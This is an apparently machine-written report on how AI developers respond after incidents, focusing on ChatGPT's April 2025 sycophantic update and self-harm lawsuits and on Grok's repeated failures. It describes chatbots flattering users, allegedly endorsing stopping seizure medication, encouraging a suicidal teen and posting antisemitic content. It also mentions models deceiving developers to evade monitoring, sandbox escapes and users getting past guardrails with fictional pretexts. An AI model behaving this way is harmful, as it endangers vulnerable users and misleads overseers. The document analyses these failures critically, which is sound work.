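# How AI Developers Respond After Incidents Caused by Foreseeable, Unmitigated Hazards

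## Foreseeable hazards and the kinds of response that follow an incident

When an artificial intelligence system harms someone, the company that built it usually responds. It may switch the system off, apologise, look for the cause, pay the victims or change how it builds the next version. The post-incident response is everything a developer does because of an incident, from containment in the first hours to lasting changes in practice. Some incidents surprise everyone, but others arise from hazards that somebody had already described, or that an ordinary check would have found, and that the developer did not address. These incidents raise the question of whether repairs made afterwards can replace a search for hazards beforehand.

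### Hazards, incidents and corrective actions

A hazard is a property of a system or its setting that can cause harm. If a shop's freezer leaks onto the floor, the leak is a hazard even before anyone slips. If a customer slips and breaks a wrist, that is an incident. If she slips but catches hold of a shelf, that is a near miss, an event that reveals the hazard without causing serious harm. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from a professional body for workplace safety, also uses a wet floor to distinguish hazard from risk. Blocking off the wet patch makes a fall less likely, but the hazard remains until someone cleans up the spill.

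A hazard assessment is a structured search, before anyone uses a system, for the ways it could cause harm, with a judgement of how likely and how severe each one is. British law demands a modest version from every employer. As the regulator HSE puts the duty, the employer must identify what could cause injury or illness, decide how likely and how serious the harm would be, and then eliminate the hazard or, where that is impossible, control the risk. For the shopkeeper this means a walk round before opening. For an AI developer it means, among other things, trying to provoke a model into misbehaving and working out which outside systems it can reach. (A safety case goes further and arranges such findings into an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.)

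A corrective action is a change meant to stop an incident from happening again. The shopkeeper can put up a sign, tell the staff to mop every hour, or replace the freezer.

Two of these terms need broader definitions for AI. An "incident" here includes unauthorised effects outside the developer's control as well as injury or loss, so a model that breaks into another company's server has caused one even if the owner lost nothing measurable. "Deployment" normally means release to customers, but here it also covers a model running inside a company with a path to real systems, such as an internet connection or working passwords. Several incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing or training models, and a definition limited to released products would miss them. The OECD's definition is wide enough to include them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and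 colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems, but the paper's own discussion of monitoring deals only with systems already in production, as is still usual in the field.

### Three grades of foreseeability

A hazard counts as foreseeable if documents from before the incident show that someone knew of it, or if a standard assessment at the time would have found it.

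A hazard is most clearly foreseeable when someone inside the company already knew about it. For example, an employee may have recorded a leak in the maintenance log, or an AI developer's own testers may have seen the harmful behaviour before release. Such evidence tends to reach the public late, through courts, regulators, leaked information or the company's own account.

A hazard can also be known publicly, through published research, users' complaints or the same failure at a competitor. In that case, the developer may truthfully report that none of its staff had raised the hazard, even though anyone who looked could have learned of it.

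The most contestable grade covers hazards that nobody had written down but that a standard assessment would have found. The assessment must have been standard at the time of release, since it would be unfair to judge a 2024 release by a test invented in 2026. AI has few agreed assessments, so it is often debatable what a careful developer would have done.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough measure of how often companies knew about a type of risk before it led to an incident. Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in filings with the securities regulator, and the researchers compared those filings with incidents from three public databases. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began in 45%, and disclosed it neither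 before nor in its next filing in 50%. Among the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents, the share disclosed beforehand ranged from 41% at Meta to 93% at Tesla.

The 45% figure does not measure the share of incidents that were foreseeable. The researchers matched incidents to company filings by 24 broad types of risk, and almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A warning that AI products may contain errors does little to show that anyone foresaw a particular error. A risk's absence from a filing also does little to show that nobody foresaw it, because the law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors. The sample excludes private companies, including OpenAI. Finding out what a developer knew requires reading the documents of the individual case.

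Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge foreseeability after an incident, because people who know the outcome judge it to have been more predictable than it was. A shopkeeper may have walked past a dozen damp patches in a year, only one of which made someone slip and break a wrist. For every case below, this report therefore counts only evidence dated before the incident. An executive's later admission that the company should have known does not qualify by itself, and an investigator's conclusion qualifies only to the extent that it rests on earlier documents. Allmendinger and colleagues took much the same approach, comparing each incident with the filings in force when it began.

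The rule reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who knows the outcome can still search ten thousand memos for the one that predicted it, so it matters whether the warning stood out at the time among others of equal weight. The rule also errs in the developer's favour, because most internal papers never become public. Where no dated evidence has been found, foreseeability is unproven, which is a weaker finding than that nobody could have known.

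### From containment to new standards

Responses come in a rough order, though companies skip steps and go back.

Containment comes first and stops the harm from spreading. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists an AI provider's options: isolating the servers that run the model, revoking customers' access, freezing the pipelines that retrain it, and restricting what its agents can do. Withdrawal takes a product or feature out of use. Google did this in February 2024 when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the pause as a precedent for larger emergencies. Rollback restores an earlier version that the developer believes is safe.

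*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was an early attempt to plan these steps in advance. It sorts the tools into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can query the model, limits on its capabilities or features, bans on particular uses, and full shutdown. It organises their use into a four-stage process borrowed from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, execute, then recover and learn. In one hypothetical case, a company loosens its hourly limit on prompts, users build autonomous agents on the model, and some of the agents run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, then lifts it months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards.

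These responses require the developer to still control access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues excluded models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. They also did not offer their toolkit as a substitute for assessment. They noted that good engineering practice puts designing out hazards ahead of responding to accidents, but they wanted a plan for the hazards that get missed, because testing before release will not find everything.

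Investigation follows once the immediate danger has passed. A thorough investigation uses root cause analysis, which traces the conditions that allowed the incident and recommends corrective actions. Developers may also disclose the incident to the authorities, the victims or the public. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting a serious incident to the authorities, but does not require the report to be made public. In the securities filings that Allmendinger and colleagues examined, companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

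Compensation repays the people harmed but may leave the hazard in place. A change of practice can address the hazard itself. Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, responded to a defamatory clip by restricting content creation to verified business customers and banning topics such as politics and race. A new standard applies to others as well as the company at fault. For example, South Korea made it a crime to possess or view sexually exploitative deepfakes after a journalist exposed their spread in schools.

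### Strong and weak corrective actions

Two companies that both say they have fixed a problem may have made very different kinds of changes. Hospitals rank such changes by strength. The National Center for Patient Safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs devised the categories, and IHI's *RCA2*, a guide to investigating harm to patients, refers hospital teams to the resulting hierarchy. Strong actions change the system so that the failure is hard to repeat. Weak actions rely on people to remember, notice or comply, and IHI's *Action Hierarchy Tool* includes double checks, warnings, new policies and training among them. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* gives an example of a strong action in which an electronic record form was altered so that only a doctor of registrar grade or above can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call.

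The Minnesota Department of Health accepts weak actions as temporary measures while a team prepares stronger ones, but warns that weak actions alone are unlikely to be enough. Evidence from hospitals and other industries is needed to judge how well ranking actions by strength predicts results.

Microsoft's permanent shutdown of Tay, a chatbot that kept producing offensive messages despite several attempts to repair it, is at the strong end of AI developers' responses. Microsoft lost the product, but Tay could not offend again. YouTube's response to disturbing videos in its app for children is at the weak end. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) extracted this response from a newspaper article. YouTube removed more than 50 channels, which was a real but narrow fix. It also said that thousands of people would work around the clock to flag content, but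 this works only as long as they keep noticing the videos. According to the article's headline, the app was still showing such videos.

The hospital ranking fits AI imperfectly because "training" means something different for a model. Training a nurse is a weak response because people forget. Retraining a model does alter the system, but it usually makes a behaviour rarer without making it impossible, and Popchanovska and colleagues cite studies arguing that training on human ratings may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. It would be reasonable to place a written instruction to the model near the weak end, retraining somewhere in the middle, and removing a network connection or a permission near the strong end.

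### What companies do in practice

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest count of responses. It covers 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection built largely on press reports. The researchers identified ten kinds of response by reading 200 cases closely, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to code the whole set. One incident can have several responses.

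| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Share in which AI companies acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by a responsible party | 541 | 51% | 46% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | 7% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | 9% |
| Design or development change | 112 | 11% | 10% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | 3% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | 5% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | 4% |

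AI companies made statements more than four times as often as they changed a design, and a "statement" may be an apology, a justification or a denial. Investigations were common, but regulators conducted them in 220 incidents and AI companies in only 72.

The smaller figures are uncertain. The model agreed with human coders on actions 87% of the time, but only 80% of the time on design changes and on compensation, which is four errors in a test of twenty cases. Half of those twenty cases were positive, whereas compensation is rare in the full set. If the model wrongly coded compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, nearly half of the 65 cases it found would be errors.

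Relying on press reports, by contrast, may undercount design changes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that companies may make internal changes without disclosing them, so the true share could be well above 11%. The set also includes harms done by people misusing AI tools, where the developer may have had little to redesign. The ordering in the table is probably right, but the exact percentages are less reliable, and they don't measure whether a change worked.

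### Why incident records are hard to compare

Two other studies counted responses and reached very different rates. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found 48 with a tagged response, or 5%. Popchanovska and colleagues found some mitigating action in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles, or 71%. Most of the gap comes from differences in how responses were counted. The database's editors tag official acknowledgements from developers and deployers, and began doing so only in 2023. The 71% is a share of articles rather than incidents, and it includes court cases, fines and refusals to accept blame.

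Accounts of the same incident can differ on how the company responded. Xiao and colleagues report that Air Canada promised to update its chatbot after it misinformed a customer, while Popchanovska and colleagues report that the airline suspended it altogether. Both accounts may be correct if they describe different months, but suspending a chatbot is a much stronger corrective action than promising to update it.

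Sidhu and colleagues trace the problem to differing definitions of an incident. The OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents as events that have caused harm. The AI Incident Database also includes near harm, and AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers certain events before anyone is injured, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A sandbox escape that hurts nobody could therefore appear in one incident record but not another.

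Another of their open problems, whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or two, matters more for judging whether repairs hold. Allmendinger and colleagues, following the AI Incident Database, treat an ongoing episode as a single incident. This suits their purpose, but a failure that recurs after an unsuccessful repair might not get its own entry. Press reports also rarely contain enough technical detail to show whether two failures share a cause, a weakness that Richards and colleagues concede in the database they studied.

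The databases therefore cannot show whether repairs work, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. The same three questions apply to each case: what the developer or anyone else knew before the incident, what the developer changed afterward, and whether the same kind of failure recurred. Recurrence means a later incident, after corrective action, from the same hazard or a close variant of it. The absence of a recurrence is weak evidence that a repair worked if the system was switched off during that time, or if nobody outside the company could have noticed a failure.

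## ChatGPT: the flattering update of April 2025 and the self-harm cases

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot flatter users. Four months later the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued the company over his suicide. Both episodes involve a chatbot going along with a user when it shouldn't. Because OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the first, the second gives some idea of how far lessons from one incident carry over to a closely related hazard.

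### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI's post-mortem of the April update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), includes not only flattery but also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

Training can produce this tendency. After a model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and the weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up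 and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Some invented numbers show how two added reward signals can together make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one, even if neither would alone. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.2*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*, so the candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one half. If two teams each add a signal that behaves like the user ratings, with a weight of 0.3, either signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.74 to 0.62. With both, the combined weight is 0.6 and the flattering answer is ahead by 0.74 to 0.68.

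OpenAI's diagnosis resembles this example. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. If the diagnosis is right, the pressure towards flattery existed before the update, which only weakened the restraint on it.

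### Five days in April

OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. Staff monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see clearly that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was fast containment for a product with 500 million weekly users, a figure from *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter statement OpenAI published before its post-mortem.

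Before the update to GPT-4o, OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while". OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet none of the tests in the launch process tracked it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but mainly to follow progress over time.

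Some expert testers did report that the new version felt slightly off. It is easy to make too much of that remark now. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, according to OpenAI, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Testers may well have had vague doubts about earlier versions that turned out fine. The missing test is better evidence that the hazard was foreseeable, because spotting the gap takes no hindsight. A company that has written down that its model should not do something can check whether it does. (The Model Spec was public. The rest of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, written after the event.)

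The testers were uneasy, but users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group and compared their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI launched the update on that basis and later called the decision "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post-mortem, Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had used the model. He had found OpenAI's first statement thin, but he compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

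The A/B test had a deeper flaw, because it counted, among other things, the thumbs-up ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. A model that has learned to flatter will score well on such a test because it flatters, so the favourable result was very weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, but it did not explain this circularity.

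### What OpenAI promised to change

The first statement dealt largely with training. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to let users choose among several default personalities. The post-mortem of 2 May focused on how the company makes launch decisions.

| Promise of 2 May 2025 | What the promise left open |
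|---|---|
| Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when user tests look good | How bad the problem must be, and who decides |
| Sycophancy tests become part of launch review | The pass mark, and whether OpenAI would publish the scores |
| Volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before general release | Which updates |
| Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision | How much more |
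| Better automated tests and A/B experiments | Which new signals, and by what date |
| OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations | Which limitations count as known |

Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes. Willison was pleased at the prospect of finally getting proper ones. The other five promises concern decisions inside OpenAI, which outsiders can judge mostly by how later models behave.

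The promise to block launches is the most far-reaching on paper. It would have changed the outcome in April if someone had acted on the testers' doubts. But it depends on a manager being willing to hold back a version that users like, based on evidence that OpenAI admits may not be perfectly quantifiable. This puts it near the weak end of the hospital ranking, among the actions that rely on people's vigilance. A sycophancy test with a fixed pass mark would be stronger. Changing the reward would be stronger still because it acts on the cause, although long-term satisfaction is an odd target, since someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

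The rollback was a limited repair because it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, along with whatever tendency to flatter that version already had. GPT-4o stayed in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

The lawsuit in that article concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who reportedly died the day before the withdrawal. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days, without a doctor's approval. They also allege that it praised her for refusing a blood test that might have exposed the falling drug levels and told her not to mention the reduction at a medical appointment. If the chat records bear this out, the model endorsed a dangerous decision because she had already made it. This would be sycophancy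 in the broad sense used in the post-mortem, more than nine months after OpenAI promised to test for it.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule that users cannot override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. The family's lawyers cite this difference to argue that OpenAI knew how to build a hard limit and chose not to build one here. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It had not answered in court when the article appeared, and the allegations are unproven.

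Retiring GPT-4o was a strong action against the faults of GPT-4o. A successor trained on similar signals could still acquire the same tendency.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The flattering update came out two weeks later, so it cannot have contributed to his death. Undoing the update therefore could not fix whatever had gone wrong in his conversations with ChatGPT.

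His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it as the first suit of its kind against the company. By the family's account, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began confiding suicidal thoughts to it that November. They allege that it gave him information about methods from January 2025 and discouraged him from telling his family. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from lawyers who bring such cases, alleges that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" the boy.

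Fortune (2025) reported the family's claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* reports that self-harm flags on Adam's account rose tenfold. The organisation advised the family's lawyers, so this is evidence from one side. An amended complaint in October 2025 alleged that before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations when its monitoring detected suicidal thinking.

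If the family can prove this, the hazard was foreseeable in the clearest of the ways set out earlier, since OpenAI's own records showed it. An automated flag is not quite the same as a person knowing, and perhaps nobody at the company ever looked at Adam's. But that would hardly help OpenAI, because it would mean someone had chosen to design a system that recorded warnings without alerting anyone.

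OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. OpenAI's lawyers said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. They added that he had bypassed its warnings with pretexts, such as building a fictional character, and had found information about suicide elsewhere. They also claimed he had written that he reached out to people around him and they ignored him.

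Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also argued Adam broke its terms of service, which forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI has accused the family of quoting the chats selectively, but outsiders cannot check this because the logs in its filing are sealed.

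Whether ChatGPT caused the death is a question for the court, but it is easier to judge if the hazard was foreseeable. OpenAI's lawyers listed Adam's "unforeseeable use" of the product among the possible causes of the harm. The phrase is one of a long string of alternatives and may be little more than legal routine, but it looks weak. A company does not forbid people to ask about suicide unless it expects some of them to ask. In its post-mortem, nearly four months before the lawsuit, OpenAI also mentioned testing models on questions about suicide as part of its normal launch process.

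Character.AI, a competitor that offers chatbots with invented personalities, had also faced an earlier case. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to one of its chatbots. Lawyers filed a wrongful-death suit against the company that October, the month before Adam is said to have begun confiding in ChatGPT. By the time the Raines sued, the judge had let most of the claims against Character.AI proceed and had rejected its argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Anyone at OpenAI who followed the news in late 2024 could have learned that a teenager's long, intimate exchange with a chatbot might end in suicide.

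The figure of more than 100 referrals supports OpenAI's claim that the safeguard was working. But if the figure is accurate, the conversations continued despite those referrals. Referring someone to a crisis line is a kind of warning. It may well help many users, but it leaves the next step to a person who is in no state to take it. Ending the conversation or bringing in another person would have required less of Adam.

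### Why tests of single answers miss this hazard

OpenAI's description of its launch process refers to testing models' answers on topics such as suicide. A model can answer every such question acceptably and still, over months, become a lonely teenager's only confidant.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, base this argument on 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving people under 18. Most come from the OECD's incident monitor, and the rest from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. For each incident, the researchers recorded the harm and the failure most directly involved. They attributed 779 incidents (59%) to how people and organisations had deployed, governed or designed the product, 297 to misuse, 196 (15%) to technical failures of the model and 59 to the handling of private data. In 146 cases, the main failure was over-reliance or misleadingly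 human-like design.

Jiao and colleagues use the Setzer case as one of their worked examples. They note that Character.AI had no way to direct users who showed signs of self-harm to crisis help, and that it made emotionally intimate role-play available to a minor. The whole exchange could end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. They recommend evaluating entire sessions, letting guardians see some of what is going on, and making escalation mandatory. They also argue that companion-style features should be off by default for minors, with an age check better than asking users how old they are.

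The study's counts deserve less trust than its argument. The coders' agreement on failure types was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which by convention is just enough for tentative conclusions. The counts also depend partly on how the researchers defined the categories. In 2023, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers classed this as a failure of context, though one could as easily blame the model. The study does not compare the incidents with the benchmark scores of the systems involved, so the contrast in its title is an inference. The data probably understate slow harms such as growing dependence, because these rarely make the news.

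None of this affects the point about long conversations, which follows from how the tests work. Evaluators who look at answers one at a time will not see a pattern that takes weeks to form.

### How far the lessons of May reached

OpenAI had identified closely related risks in its post-mortem of the flattering update, whose opening paragraph lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns that sycophancy can raise. OpenAI also disclosed that it was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but that this work was not yet part of its deployment process. It promised to add sycophancy tests to that process but made no similar promise about emotional reliance.

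So by 2 May 2025 OpenAI had identified the neighbouring hazard in writing and had people studying it, but its specific new test was for the behaviour that had just caused a public embarrassment. The post-mortem did acknowledge that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it promised to make this use a more meaningful part of the company's safety work. That is an intention, with no test or date attached. (Adam Raine had died three weeks earlier. Nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI knew of it.)

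OpenAI made its specific commitments at the end of August, when the Raines sued. Fortune reported that the company would strengthen safeguards in longer conversations, de-escalate exchanges with users in crisis and make emergency services easier to reach. By promising the first of these, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards had been too weak in long conversations. It also announced plans to let parents monitor their children's use. By late November, according to Thubron, ChatGPT was no longer supposed to discuss suicide with under-18s, though OpenAI had relaxed some mental health restrictions a month after introducing the changes.

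Thubron presents these changes as a result of the lawsuit. Some of the work may have started earlier, since a company can delay an announcement until it needs one. But on the public record, the crisis safeguards came soon after the lawsuit and long after the May review.

The safeguards also vary widely in strength. Refusing to discuss suicide with minors changes the system itself and is fairly strong if the system can identify minors, but a teenager who is refused may stop talking to anyone. Parental monitoring works only if a parent uses it and notices the problem in time.

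In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people need these safeguards. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures count people in distress, not harm done by ChatGPT, since most of them might have been in distress without a chatbot. But a safeguard that failed one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people would fail 12,000 people a week. At that scale, retraining that makes bad responses rarer is worthwhile, but it will still leave a great many of them.

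The estimates also dispose of any doubt about foreseeability from then on. After October 2025 OpenAI had its own count of people at risk.

### A death after the new safeguards

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, almost eight months after OpenAI announced its changes. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account. He had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework and hobbies. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. His parents allege that over three months it steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in harmful ways, despite being aware of his age. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. The family alleges that OpenAI did not alert them or the authorities in the 23 days between then and his death.

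If that account holds up, a minor's long conversation moved towards suicide without any adult hearing about it, even after OpenAI had announced measures for long conversations, minors and parents. The same kind of failure would then have recurred despite those measures, but one death is not enough to show how many others the new safeguards prevented. That would require comparing the rate of dangerous conversations before and after the changes, measured in the same way, ideally by someone other than OpenAI.

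The account is also one-sided so far. The family says police found no history of mental illness and identified prolonged exposure to AI-generated philosophical discussion as a contributing factor, but the family is a plaintiff, so its description of the police findings needs to be checked against the original.

### Where the litigation stands

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped the Raine case with eleven other suits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over, which barred new motions over the exchange of evidence. The order is procedural and makes no findings about what ChatGPT did.

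The petition behind that order links the self-harm cases to the flattering update. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's design fostered psychological dependency through features including human-like mannerisms, a memory that stored intimate details, and heightened sycophancy that mirrored and affirmed users' emotions. They treat sycophancy and emotional reliance as parts of one defect, whereas OpenAI's promises in May addressed them separately, with testing for sycophancy and research on emotional reliance.

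A federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, has also survived an early procedural challenge. In August 2025, a man killed his mother and himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026), the judge held in April 2026 that the case could proceed despite a similar suit in state court.

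Other claims go beyond self-harm, and the support for them varies. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit by the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who claims that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. In another suit, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

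State governments have joined in. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, recount. The main charge is that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were not. The states object to the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, to guardrails that users can easily get round and to a lack of proper steps to find out which users are children. They also point to whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. (Some of the complaints reach as far as OpenAI's autonomous agents, whose break-in at another company belongs to a later case.)

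The states describe ChatGPT's sycophancy as a way to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency, while OpenAI describes it as an accident of training that its tests missed. The post-mortem partly supports both accounts, since it describes an unplanned interaction between reward signals but also a launch that went ahead because users liked the result. If the states are right, OpenAI will continue to have a commercial interest in approving models that fail sycophancy tests. Internal messages from before 24 April 2025 about what staff expected the thumbs-up signal to do would help greatly to show which account is true, and the plaintiffs' best chance of seeing them is through the exchange of evidence in these cases.

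## Grok: repeated incidents and the fix made after each

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, failed publicly three times in the eight months after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. Grok replies to users in public posts on X, Musk's social network, so its faults reach an audience at once, but outsiders can also count the results. xAI or X announced a repair each time, so readers can compare each repair with what went wrong next.

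### Replies about South Africa, May 2025

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about other things. Two days later, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible in the statement, which IT-Online quoted. It also did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

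xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* lists three further measures: xAI would stop employees from editing the prompt without authorisation, it added unspecified checks to its code review, and it would monitor Grok constantly so as to respond faster when automated checks failed. The authorisation rule addressed the stated cause, and it is a fairly strong action if software enforces it. Publication and monitoring are weaker, and the review checks are hard to grade without knowing what they were.

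The stated cause was not new. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. If both explanations are right, the company had known for three months that one person could alter Grok's public answers without approval. (Soon after the South Africa replies, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. xAI did not immediately clarify whether the same change was responsible.)

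### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". xAI updated some of the code between X and the model at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update stayed live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI first deleted posts and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), took action to block hate speech before Grok posted it. It also took the bot offline. Its fuller explanation followed at the end of the week. The update had brought back a set of "deprecated instructions", a phrase from the statement that The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* (2025) reproduced. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI's explanation was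 that the old code left Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The company removed the code and overhauled the system, as JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* reported.

xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Deleting the code removed the cause if the company was right, but only a trigger if Musk was, in which case the tendency stayed in the model until xAI trained a better one. Both could be partly right, since an instruction to echo other people's posts does more damage in a model that has learned from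 a lot of bad ones.

According to xAI, the instructions came in with a software update, which the controls it announced in May did not cover. Those controls governed employees who edit the prompt. The constant monitoring did not prevent the failure from lasting 16 hours, though some of those hours were overnight in the United States and the worst posts may not have started immediately. xAI still acted much faster than OpenAI did in rolling back ChatGPT, but praise for Hitler is far easier to spot than flattery.

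### Editing photographs of real people

On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. The Independent reported that the feature could remove people's clothes or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. The surge of such images began two days later, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

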